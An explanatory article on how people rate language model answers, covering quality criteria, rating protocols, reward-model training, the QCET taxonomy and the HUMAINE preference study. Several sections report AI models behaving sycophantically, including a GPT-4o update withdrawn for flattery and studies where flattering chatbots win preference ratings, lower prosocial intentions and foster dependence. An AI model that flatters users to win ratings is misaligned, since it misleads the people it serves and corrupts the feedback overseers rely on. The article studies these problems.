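# Human ratings of language model outputs: criteria, protocols and realism

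## What it means to rate a language model's answer

A human rating of a language model's output is a person's recorded judgement of something the model wrote. Much of what people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no single correct answer. There are many good ways to explain a tax form or console a friend, for example, so researchers and developers ask people to judge the outputs. These raters may be specialists, paid crowd workers or ordinary users. Their judgements help determine which of two models is considered better and how the next model behaves. Researchers also use them to check the automated systems that now do a good deal of the rating.

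### Two answers about a missed tablet

Suppose someone takes a tablet once a day, at eight in the morning. At six one morning they notice yesterday's tablet still in the box and ask two chatbots what to do. Answer A is short and dry. It tells them to skip the missed tablet, take today's at eight, never take two to catch up, and check the leaflet, because some medicines have their own rules. Answer B is longer and kinder. It first reassures them that this happens to everyone, then advises them to take the missed tablet straight away and carry on as normal.

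B's advice is wrong at six in the morning because it leads to two tablets two hours apart, though it would have been fine at noon the day before. *Advising on missed or delayed doses of medicines*, from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, gives the general rule that a person who forgets a once-daily medicine should take it when they remember, unless the next dose is due within a few hours, and should never take a double dose. Insulin, contraceptive pills and drugs for Parkinson's disease are among the exceptions, so A's line about the leaflet matters.

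Chatbots make this sort of mistake. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 55 questions about HIV medicines. One question was about a missed dose of Biktarvy, which patients should take if they are no more than 18 hours late and otherwise skip. Four chatbots gave this rule correctly, but the free version of ChatGPT recommended taking the dose as soon as possible and left out the time limit.

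Now put A and B in front of a rater. What comes back depends on the question.

To answer "Which do you prefer?", raters judge which of two or more outputs is better, and they can choose for any reason. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems, one sycophantic (it flattered and agreed), one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic system won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

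A direct rating judges one output by itself, for example by asking "Is it accurate, from 1 to 5?" A pharmacist would mark B down, but someone who doesn't know the rule has to rely mostly on how the answer sounds, so their score measures apparent accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 lay participants judged medical answers without knowing who or what had written them. They called doctors' answers valid 81% of the time, and AI answers that a panel of physicians had marked as low in accuracy 87% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI answers came from GPT-3, which is long obsolete, but there is no obvious reason why a layperson should find a newer model's rarer mistakes easier to spot.

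When asked "What would you now do?", the rater names an action, such as waiting until eight or swallowing the tablet now, which a researcher can mark right or wrong. This makes the rater's reply an outcome measure, which records what happened when people used the model, such as whether they decided correctly or how long they took, rather than their opinion of it. It is a weak measure when the tablet is imaginary, because the rater doesn't have to act on the reply. An accurate answer from the model can still fail this test if people misread it or never gave the model the facts it needed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and some with whatever they would normally use at home. The models, working alone from the full scenario, named a relevant condition in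 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without a chatbot. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this gap, though its size may well have changed since, as the models were from 2024.

### Criteria and protocols

Unlike the preference question, the accuracy question names a quality criterion, the single aspect of quality that a rating is meant to assess. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) suggest finding the criterion in any study by asking what makes one system better than another in that study. For the accuracy question, a better system is roughly one whose answers contain fewer errors. For "which do you prefer?", there is no single answer because it depends on the rater.

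The choice of criterion can change which chatbot ranks first. Huang and colleagues had pharmacists score every chatbot answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Kimi came first for accuracy, at 4.44, but fourth of five chatbots for clarity. Qwen came first for clarity and DeepSeek for completeness. Anyone choosing the best of these chatbots for patients therefore has to decide which criteria matter most.

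A criterion is only one part of the rating protocol, which also specifies the questions, raters, materials, setting and analysis. For the missed tablet, the protocol would specify whether the rater is a pharmacist or a patient, whether they see A and B side by side or only one of them, whether they have the official guidance to hand, how many answers they judge in a sitting, and what happens when two raters disagree. In the HIV study, two clinical pharmacists with more than ten years' experience scored the answers without knowing which model had written each one. When their scores differed by a point or more, a more senior pharmacist decided. If patients had scored the answers instead, the "accuracy" scores could have meant something different, even if the form still used the same word.

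### Reliable and still invalid

Reliability is the degree to which ratings stay the same across raters or occasions. The two pharmacists agreed well, giving identical scores on about 87% of 1,375 items. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 for accuracy and 0.64 for clarity, a more subjective criterion. High agreement does not establish validity, which is the degree to which a rating measures what it is said to measure.

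If eighty out of a hundred members of the public choose B over A, and eighty out of another hundred do the same a month later, the result is very reliable. The researcher can validly conclude that people like B better, but not that B gives better advice about medicines. Adding more raters would not make the second conclusion valid.

A rater's score can be written as *s = q + b + e*, where *q* is the quality the study is trying to measure, *b* is a bias that raters share, such as a preference for reassuring answers, and *e* is random error that differs from rater to rater. Averaging over *n* independent raters shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√*n*. If the random error in a single score is typically one point, the error in the average is typically 0.2 points with 25 raters and 0.02 with 2,500. The average therefore approaches *q + b* rather than *q*, because averaging does not reduce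 the shared bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Answer length is a likely source of *b*. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raters can consistently prefer longer answers even when length has nothing to do with correctness.

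Reliability still matters. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. If pharmacists' accuracy scores for B were scattered from 1 to 5, we could learn very little about B from any one score.

Validity also depends on the purpose of the rating. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a procedure from the social sciences that helps researchers keep track of that purpose. A researcher starts with a loose idea, such as "good advice about a missed dose", and narrows it to an explicit definition. The definition might require the advice to give the right action for the hours that have passed, warn against doubling up and mention exceptions. The researcher then writes the question, chooses the raters and sets the scale. This order makes it easier to tell whether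 the definition omits something important or the question fails to capture the definition. Wallach and colleagues add that researchers have to check validity again in each new context. For example, a definition that works for an everyday tablet could be dangerous for insulin.

### What people use the ratings for

The simplest use of ratings is to compare models. A developer shows raters, or a small share of live users, answers from the old and new versions and checks which version does better. If raters prefer answers like B, the comparison will favor the more soothing version.

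Developers also use ratings to train language models. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. Next they ask people to compare pairs of answers, A and B. A comparison alone records which answer the rater picked, but not why. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, *r*. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks B over A depends only on the difference between the two numbers: P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)). Equal numbers give 50%, and a difference of 2 in B's favour gives about 88%. Whenever a rater picks B, training makes that pick more probable by raising r_B relative to r_A. In the last step, the language model writes many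 answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

That omission does harm when raters have poor reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Developers no longer rely only on human preferences at this stage of training. For problems with checkable answers, they also train models directly on whether the answer is right. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. But raters judge style and substance together, so a rater who picks answer B for its kindness also votes for the extra tablet.

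Finally, people use human ratings to check automated judges. An automated judge is a language model used in place of a human rater. It receives the question and both answers, and returns a verdict. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of answers, and people usually test it by measuring how often its verdicts match human ones. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, call this use of human ratings vital, and Reiter, in the lecture *Human Evaluation*, also says that validating automatic measures requires high-quality human evaluation. Testing for agreement penalizes a judge that correctly picks A when most raters chose B. It also gives a high mark to a judge that shares the raters' bias towards reassuring answers, and that judge will then apply the same bias to every answer it scores.

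A mistake of this kind got through both training and comparison at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training had included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably amplified the shift. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

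Users in such a trial may be unable to notice the harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in all. People who got sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher in quality than other participants rated more balanced ones. The sycophantic group also ended up surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who trained a model on those quality ratings would also be training it to cause this harm. The usual cross-checks might not catch the problem. A model that learned to please raters will tend to win when similar raters compare it with a rival, and an automated judge validated by its agreement with those raters will tend to confirm the win. The ratings, the comparison and the judge's verdict would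 then all rest on the same mistake.

### Where rating studies go wrong

Unclear criteria are one of three problems that account for much of the difficulty in rating answers. If a study reports only that raters found one answer "better", readers can't tell whether the raters were judging accuracy or warmth. Even a named criterion can mislead, since Belz and colleagues found that researchers used "fluency" to mean different things.

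Loosely specified protocols also make ratings hard to interpret. An average accuracy rating of 4.2 from pharmacists consulting the guidance means something different from the same average from crowd workers on their fiftieth answer of the evening. Mei and colleagues found in a large survey that published papers often omit such details.

Rating conditions are also seldom much like real use. The participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues only imagined being the patient, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A rater comparing A and B reads both to the end because that is the job. The rater is judging advice about somebody else's tablet and never learns what that person did. The person holding the box at six in the morning will probably see one answer, may read half of it, and has two hours to decide.

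## Giving quality criteria standard names and definitions

Unclear criteria were a problem in research well before chatbots became popular. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 578 papers from the main conferences on natural language generation, the field that builds programs that write text, between 2000 and 2019. Of these, 165 reported a human evaluation. Together they contained 478 evaluations of individual criteria, under 204 different names. When Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing, they were left with 71 distinct criteria. *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) gives the example of four papers that all assessed how useful a text was for completing a task, but each used a different name: dialogue efficiency, usefulness, task completion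 and productivity.

The figure of 71 is uncertain because the researchers had to work out what each evaluation had measured, and the papers often left this unclear. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 were reported without a definition of the criterion, 311 without the question that raters answered, and 98 without even a name for the criterion. Nine researchers sorted the evaluations, spending 25 to 30 minutes on each paper, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on the choice of criterion, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.12 and 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They improved their guidelines afterwards but did not test agreement again, so another team could well arrive at a different number. Howcroft and colleagues call the list a first step towards a standard.

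Chatbot research had the same problem. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists more than 27 criteria from earlier studies. One of those studies defined "fluent" as grammatically correct, and another defined "readability" the same way.

### Three meanings of fluency

To illustrate the problem, Belz and colleagues cite three papers from 2020 that reported fluency scores. The first, about a program that writes questions from product reviews, explains only that raters were "judging the question fluency". The second, about computer-written poetry, defines a fluent poem as "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". The third, about a program that writes difficult questions, defines a fluent question as one that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

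These definitions can rank the same sentences differently. "Take the missed tablet before you miss it" reads smoothly and is grammatical but makes no sense, so it should do well on the first two definitions and badly on the third. "The tablet the patient the pharmacist advised missed can wait" is grammatical and makes sense but is hard to read, so it should do badly on the first and well on the other two. A program that scores 4.2 for fluency in one of these papers is therefore not necessarily more fluent than one that scores 3.8 in another.

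Belz and colleagues conclude that the first paper assessed fluency, the second grammaticality, and the third both grammaticality and coherence. They say they can't be sure about the first paper without seeing the question its raters answered. Their reading of the third is also uncertain, because Belz, Mille and Howcroft had found three criteria in the same definition in 2020. Across the whole survey, Howcroft and colleagues matched the name "fluency" to 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, "readability" to 10 and "coherence" to 8.

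### Isolating the criterion

Belz, Mille and Thomson built QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy, to give each of these meanings its own name. It is a hierarchy of standard criteria, each with a definition, an example from a published study and sample questions for raters. Researchers can use it to identify what an earlier study assessed or to choose criteria for a new one.

The first step is to separate what a study assessed from how it did so. Belz, Mille and Howcroft express the separation as two sums:

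- quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure
- evaluation measure + experiment design = evaluation method

The evaluation mode consists of three choices. Researchers can collect opinions (subjective) or counts and timings (objective). They can evaluate one system at a time (absolute) or several together (relative), which is roughly the difference between a direct rating and a comparison. They can assess the output itself (intrinsic) or its effect on something outside the system, such as a user's success at a task (extrinsic). The experiment design covers everything else, including the number of raters, their expertise, their instructions and the scale.

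After setting aside the details specific to a study, the researcher completes the sentence "A better system is one that...". Belz and colleagues try this on two studies that look quite different. In one, eight people booked flights by talking to a program. In the other, 200 paid participants used search engines to attempt tasks that other people had found difficult. Both studies recorded how long people took, so the sentence ends the same way for both, with "enables the user to complete a task more quickly". The QCET name for this criterion is Task Completion Speed.

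Sometimes the definition doesn't help much. Belz and colleagues define fluency only by stating that a better system produces more fluent output. They keep the definition bare on purpose, because words such as "grammatical" or "readable" would bring in other criteria. They add in a note that fluent text flows well and doesn't make the reader stop abruptly, and raters would need that note more than the definition.

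If a study's criterion name, definition and question don't match, the question takes priority, because that is what the raters answered. In a 2018 study, researchers reported scores for "naturalness" but had asked, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Belz and colleagues classify this as Native Speaker Likeness. Raters need to know the situation to judge naturalness. In Belz and colleagues' example, a native speaker could easily say "Is your bank account overdrawn?", but it would be unnatural while giving cooking instructions.

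### The branches of the taxonomy

Three further questions determine where a criterion belongs in QCET. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording the details of a rating study, includes earlier versions of all three.

The first concerns the frame of reference, or what raters judge the output against. Raters can assess spelling from the output alone, but to assess relevance they also need the input, such as the user's question. Some criteria need a target output, which is an example of a good answer prepared in advance. Others depend on something external, such as official guidance or a user with a task to complete.

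Criteria also differ in the type of quality they assess. Correctness criteria are based on countable errors, so an output with no errors is perfect. Goodness criteria, such as clarity, range from worse to better but have no point at which an output is perfect. An answer with no unclear sentences might still be clearer. For feature criteria, such as length, whether more or less is better depends on the output's purpose. A summary should usually be short, but a bedtime story perhaps should not.

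The last question is whether the criterion concerns the output's form (how it says something), its content (what it says) or both together. Grammaticality, for instance, is the correctness of the output's form, judged from the output alone.

The two published versions of QCET give different numbers of criteria. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), a short conference paper from July, gives 114 criteria drawn from 933 evaluations. The extended version from September gives 111. It is the better one to cite, because its appendix lists 111 criteria and that total equals the 92 criteria in place before the last two surveys plus the 19 those surveys added.

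### Splitting up "helpfulness"

Suppose a developer asks raters which of two answers about the missed tablet is more helpful. Answer A is dry but correctly advises skipping the tablet, while Answer B is kind but wrongly advises taking it at once. "Helpful" could refer to any of the criteria below, and the choice of criterion can decide which answer wins. The questions below ask raters to compare answers, but each could be reworded as a direct rating ("To what degree is this answer clear?").

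| Criterion in QCET | Frame of reference, type, aspect | Question for raters | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Factual Accuracy | External source, correctness, content | Going by the official guidance provided, which answer contains fewer errors? | A |
| Similarity to Target Outputs (content/meaning) | Target output, goodness, content | Which answer is closer in meaning to the pharmacist's model answer? | A |
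| Specificity (relative to input) | Input, feature, content | Which answer's advice is more specific to the times the person gave? | A |
| Clarity | Output alone, goodness, both | Which answer is clearer? | Hard to say |
| Appropriateness (content/meaning) | External situation, goodness, content | Which answer takes better account of how the person may be feeling? | B |
| Usefulness for Task/Information Need | External user and task, goodness, both | Which answer would be more useful for deciding when to take the next tablet? | Depends on the rater |

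Specificity is a feature criterion, so the developer has to decide whether more or less of it is better. More specific advice is probably better for an everyday tablet, but a good answer about insulin might be less specific and send the person to a pharmacist.

The table omits the degree to which an output answers the question in the input. This criterion seems well suited to chatbots, but QCET defines it as giving "more complete and accurate answers", and an answer can be complete and wrong. Raters would have to decide for themselves how to weigh completeness against accuracy, which was also the problem with the third definition of fluency.

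The usefulness row is harder because different ways of measuring usefulness can give different results. A pharmacist would choose A, while a layperson might well choose B. An outcome measure, such as how many people can then name the right time for their next tablet, should favour A. QCET classes both the lay raters' opinion and the outcome measure as usefulness for a task, and separates them only by evaluation mode. Belz, Mille and Howcroft group real studies this way, putting one that asked people how useful a manual was with one that measured whether users had got the information they needed.

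Yet Belz and colleagues expect two well-designed evaluations of the same criterion, with the same systems, task and data, to usually agree on which system is better. Neither version of the QCET paper tests this. Belz and colleagues could reply that asking laypeople to judge medical advice isn't good design, but then their expectation depends mostly on what counts as "well-designed". At least for chatbot advice, a QCET name isn't enough to show that two studies are comparable, because readers also need to know whether the researchers collected opinions or recorded outcomes.

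Separate questions don't guarantee separate judgements, either. Belz, Mille and Howcroft point to several studies in which scores for apparently very different criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99, even when researchers had collected the scores separately to stop raters from mixing up the criteria. Systems that are good at one thing may tend to be good at the other, or raters may form one general impression and report it twice. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right, so a developer who used the six questions above would want to check whether raters who liked B's kindness had also rated it higher for clarity.

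### Describing what researchers already do

Belz and colleagues built QCET descriptively, starting from the criteria that researchers were already using. They grouped criteria that assessed the same thing and, where possible, gave each group its most common name. They argue that a list prescribing what researchers ought to assess would be very hard to justify objectively, since it would rest at best on theory from outside the field and at worst on intuition.

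This argument is reasonable, and the approach is practical because researchers can match their existing criteria to the list without first accepting a theory of good writing. The list also seems to cover published work well. When Belz and colleagues checked 120 randomly chosen papers from 2022 to 2024, they found 455 uses of criteria and only 19 criteria that weren't already on the list. Nearly all of the 19 came from automatic measures rather than human ratings.

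But those papers came from the main conference of the same research field, so the check measures how well QCET covers the criteria the field already uses. It can't detect criteria that the whole field has neglected. The procedure for building QCET even removes them. One step added criteria that seemed logically to belong, and the next deleted any for which a literature search found no study that had used them. The QCET paper notes that anyone can extend the taxonomy later, but under the same rule somebody would first have to publish a study using the new criterion.

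Theory from outside the field may also be less of a last resort than the argument implies. The 2020 survey, which Belz and Mille co-wrote, called it desirable to base a standard on concepts studied at length in other fields, such as readability. Criteria drawn from users' needs also start outside the existing papers.

Because QCET describes the criteria the field uses, it includes vague ones. It lists "helpfulness" with no further explanation as Usefulness (nonspecific), so a researcher can give a vague question a standard name without making it any clearer. Another entry, Win Rate, defines a better system as one whose outputs more often beat a rival's. This is a way of comparing systems, and no aspect of quality remains once the evaluation mode is set aside, as QCET's own first step requires.

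Other gaps are deliberate. QCET covers the quality of outputs, and Belz and colleagues leave social, legal and ethical criteria, such as bias and the responsible treatment of users, to other possible taxonomies. They also exclude user-experience criteria that concern a product's interface, but include satisfaction and ease of use where these depend on the outputs. This boundary makes sense for a translation component inside a larger program, but it is harder to draw for a chatbot, because the conversation is most of the product. In the missed-tablet example, QCET has a criterion for the false statement in answer B but none for the harm that could follow from it. A count of errors would give the advice to take two tablets two hours apart the same weight as a mistake about the tablet's colour, unless the researchers added a measure of severity.

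In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found several of these gaps when they tried to sort the criteria in recent papers into QCET. They had to add six criteria: harmful content, bias, appropriate refusal, engagingness, empathy and creativity. The first two are clearly among the subjects that QCET leaves to others. Researchers had often used engagingness (248 recorded uses), creativity (157) and empathy (108), which are qualities of the output or its effect on the reader. In the table above, B's kindness went under appropriateness because QCET had no closer match.

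### What researchers assess now

Yang and colleagues used language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They collected 7,418 labels for criteria, counting trivial variants such as "fluency" and "Fluency" separately. They then used a language model to match the labels to the 111 QCET criteria plus the six new ones, with a separate category for overall quality and general preference. The table shows how many papers used each of the ten most common criteria for human raters and the ten most common for automated judges. A dash means the criterion was outside that top ten.

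| Criterion | Human raters | Automated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 806 | – |
| Relevance to Input | 805 | 438 |
| Factual Truth | 778 | 465 |
| Correctness of Outputs | 694 | 480 |
| Coherence | 630 | 279 |
| Overall quality or preference | 499 | 223 |
| Consistency with Input | 476 | 260 |
| Absence of Omissions | 408 | 196 |
| Informativeness | 391 | – |
| Internal Consistency | 333 | 187 |
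| Absence of harmful content | – | 241 |
| Usefulness (nonspecific) | – | 236 |

Fluency is still at the top of the human column, but the totals cover six years. Yang and colleagues found that its use had fallen sharply in studies of dialogue, and they suggest this is because modern models nearly always write fluently. In studies of summaries, researchers have been moving from fluency and informativeness towards factual accuracy and omissions.

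The language model matched criteria by name alone, without seeing their definitions or the questions that raters answered. This is a large limitation of the counts, and Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge it. Two people checked 155 of the matches and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, so the sorting of names was sensible. But the 2020 survey had found 15 meanings behind the name "fluency", and the 806 papers are mostly ones that used the word, whatever they meant by it. Similarly, many papers that used "accuracy" were placed under Correctness of Outputs, which in QCET often concerns whether an output is the right kind of thing, such as whether a program that should write a question has written one. If pharmacists scored the two tablet answers for "accuracy" against official guidance, the study would belong under Relative Factual Accuracy, but nobody could tell that from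 the name.

Usefulness is the most surprising absence from the human column. In Howcroft and colleagues' survey of papers from 2000 to 2019, usefulness for a task tied for first with grammaticality, with 39 evaluations each. Some of the apparent fall may come from the method, since that survey covered narrower conferences and classified studies by what they had measured, whatever name they used. Usefulness is in the top ten for automated judges, and most of those papers used the name "helpfulness".

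## Criteria based on what users need

Usefulness for a task is a human-centred criterion because it concerns what an answer or conversation does for the person using it. A criterion isn't human-centred just because people do the rating, since they can rate an answer's grammaticality without learning whether it helped anyone. Rating usefulness requires knowing what the user wanted, what they already knew and what they did next, and a paid rater reading a stranger's conversation has to guess most of this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points to evidence that paid annotators and actual users judge models differently, and recommends asking users about their own experience.

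### The answer, the person and society

Ziems and colleagues divide evaluation into three levels: the model's outputs, people's experience of the model, and its effects on society. They put coherence at the human level, though a rater can judge it from the text alone, and they discuss long-term effects on individual users at the societal level. It is simpler to sort criteria by what a study has to observe, whether the text, the person who used the model, or many people at once.

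Accuracy, clarity and coherence, like most of the criteria in QCET, are properties of the answer. For example, a pharmacist who has never met the user can check the advice about the missed tablet. Users need accurate advice, but answer A doesn't help someone who finds it so curt that they stop reading after the first line.

Criteria based on what users need cover both experience and benefit. Experience includes satisfaction, ease of use and feeling understood. Benefit includes making a better decision or learning something. A user could have a very good experience with Answer B and still take a double dose because of it.

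A person rating one answer can see little of a model's effects on society. A chatbot might give the missed-dose rule correctly in English and wrongly in Welsh, and nobody would notice without comparing many answers in both languages. Ziems and colleagues describe résumé-screening tools that favour men, or applicants with white-sounding names. A rater could find every decision reasonable, so to detect the bias, researchers have to submit the same résumé under different names and compare the results.

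Some people affected by a model never use it. If a doctor uses a model to write clinical notes, the patient also has a stake in those notes, and asking only the doctor whether they are useful leaves the patient out. A study could recruit patients to check the notes. But no panel of raters could judge a model's effect on employment, which economists would have to measure in other ways.

### Putting the criteria to raters

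Five person-level criteria recur in discussions of what users need. Researchers could ask chatbot users about each one, but their answers are seldom enough on their own.

| Criterion | Possible question | What the study also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the person's own goal | Did you get what you came for? | The goal, written down before the conversation |
| Understanding | In your own words, what should you do now? | Someone to mark the reply |
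| Warranted trust | Would you follow this advice without checking it? | A mixture of right and wrong answers |
| Autonomy | Did you make this decision yourself? | The transcript, and a later follow-up |
| Wellbeing | How have you felt this week? | Repeated measurements and a comparison group |

Users are the best judges of whether a conversation served their goal, though their first impression may not last. Ziems and colleagues warn that people tend to overrate a tool because it is new. They also describe a longer study of a tool for writing about science on social media, in which people found the tool more useful once they had learned to work with it. A rating from a first session can therefore be too high or too low.

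To test whether people have understood a response, evaluators can ask them what they should now do and mark their answers. Asking "Was this clear?" measures only whether they feel they have understood. Marking is harder with advice about a quarrel, because there may be no agreed interpretation to mark the answers against.

Users benefit from trusting a model only when the trust is warranted. Suppose people follow 90% of one chatbot's correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones, but 80% of another chatbot's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The first chatbot would probably get higher trust ratings, but people using the second are much better at telling when to believe it. The gap between the two percentages (5 points for the first chatbot, 50 for the second) is a simple measure of warranted trust. Calculating it requires knowing which answers were right, so trust ratings alone aren't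 enough. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople accepted inaccurate AI answers about as often as doctors' answers, so a trust score would have looked excellent.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) turned autonomy into levels that a rater can apply to a transcript. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Each of these has four levels, from none to severe. For value judgements, "none" means the AI helps the user work out what they themselves value. At "moderate", the user regularly asks the AI to decide what is right ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and at "severe" they hand over moral judgement altogether. A transcript seldom reveals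 what someone values, so the levels mostly describe the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it happened.

Sharma and colleagues had a language model apply these levels to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. When they checked its ratings against human ones, more than 95% were within one level. This test is lenient, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones.

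Human raters would struggle to study the problem by reading conversations at random. The model found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in only 0.076% of conversations, or fewer than one in a thousand. Raters would find more cases by concentrating on topics such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development.

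*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) divides support for human agency into six behaviours, one of which is avoiding value manipulation. Language models write the users' questions and score the answers. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst on avoiding value manipulation, which a single autonomy score would have hidden. Because no real users take part, the benchmark can't establish how the answers affect people who read them.

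Wellbeing is the hardest of the five to fit into a rating session, because it changes over weeks and for many reasons besides the chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people's enjoyment of the chatbot diverged from their desire to keep using it, a pattern that can lead to dependence, and their psychosocial health showed no discernible benefit. A rating at the end of one conversation might have recorded the enjoyment, but it would have missed the divergence and the lack of benefit.

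A comparison group matters as much as time. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot, among college students. The researchers wanted to know whether the app raised wellbeing, protected it from declining, or both. A student whose wellbeing holds steady through a difficult term has no improvement to report, so the protection would show only in a comparison with students who didn't have the app. Participants in trials like these rate their own lives instead of the chatbot's answers.

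### The HUMAINE study

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models on several criteria. They recruited participants for the study, called HUMAINE, from 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census figures.

Participants chose their own topics. Each of them saw two unnamed models side by side, and every message they typed went to both. They had to complete at least three turns before they could rate the models, and the median conversation had six. The whole task typically took about 15 minutes. They then chose model A, model B or a tie on five dimensions:

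- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

Sending the same messages to both models keeps the comparison fair but makes the conversation less natural. If one model asks which medicine the user takes and the other doesn't, the user's reply has to fit both conversations.

The first four dimensions came from a pilot study with 514 people in the US. Each did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing a gift, with six different models, and rated the experience on 30 scales. Factor analysis of the ratings then suggested four factors. This method groups ratings that rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quality.

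The researchers still had to use their judgement. They had also tested a five-factor theory, in which the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, above the maximum possible value of 1. Participants had, in effect, not distinguished between the two. Adaptiveness seemed to belong to the same cluster, yet it is a separate dimension in the final list. Petrova and colleagues describe their four dimensions as a balance between the data and conceptual detail. Ratings within each dimension were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 to 0.97 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. But the values would also be high if participants had simply repeated a general impression on every scale.

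In the main study, participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons for overall winner and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. The share of ties was 17–20% for communication style, depending on age. For core task performance, it was 32% in the youngest group and 39% in the oldest.

The ties on trust may have occurred because the models were about equally trustworthy, or because a short conversation on an everyday topic gave people nothing to judge trust by. The rating form couldn't separate these explanations because it had no "can't tell" option, so people who had no idea would also have chosen a tie. The trust dimension also combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety, so a participant who found one model more reliable and the other more cautious might have chosen a tie.

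Most of the ties probably occurred because the conversations gave participants too little evidence to tell the models apart. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and sport and cooking, which seldom raise questions of ethics or safety, were among the most common subjects. Health was the most common, at 13%, but participants who didn't already know the answer to a medical question would have had trouble telling which model had got it wrong. The large variation between developers in HumanAgencyBench also suggests that models differ when researchers test them on ethics or safety. Some of the ties may still be due to similarity between models, since most chatbots will give equally harmless advice about cooking.

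Petrova and colleagues lean towards the same explanation in their paper and recommend scenarios designed to bring out differences in trust. In an earlier post about the project, *HUMAINE* (2025), the team had put the idea of a similar safety baseline first. Anyone could test the explanations with the team's released data. If people lacked evidence, ties on trust should be less common in conversations about health or money than in those about sport. Future studies could add a "can't tell" button.

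Participants of different ages also preferred different models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

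Some of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected all three comparisons to a similar degree, which makes the larger figure for age fairly convincing. The reason is less clear. Older people may need different things from a chatbot, or may simply have chosen different topics.

The ranking is a snapshot of models from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Even small updates changed some results. Grok-3 had a slight lead on trust in the earlier post, which covered 27 models, but Gemini led on trust in the paper.

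All three authors work at Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to participants and supplied them for this study. Their argument that developers need carefully recruited samples rather than self-selected volunteers also promotes Prolific's service. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, especially as the data are public, but it would be good for another team to repeat them.

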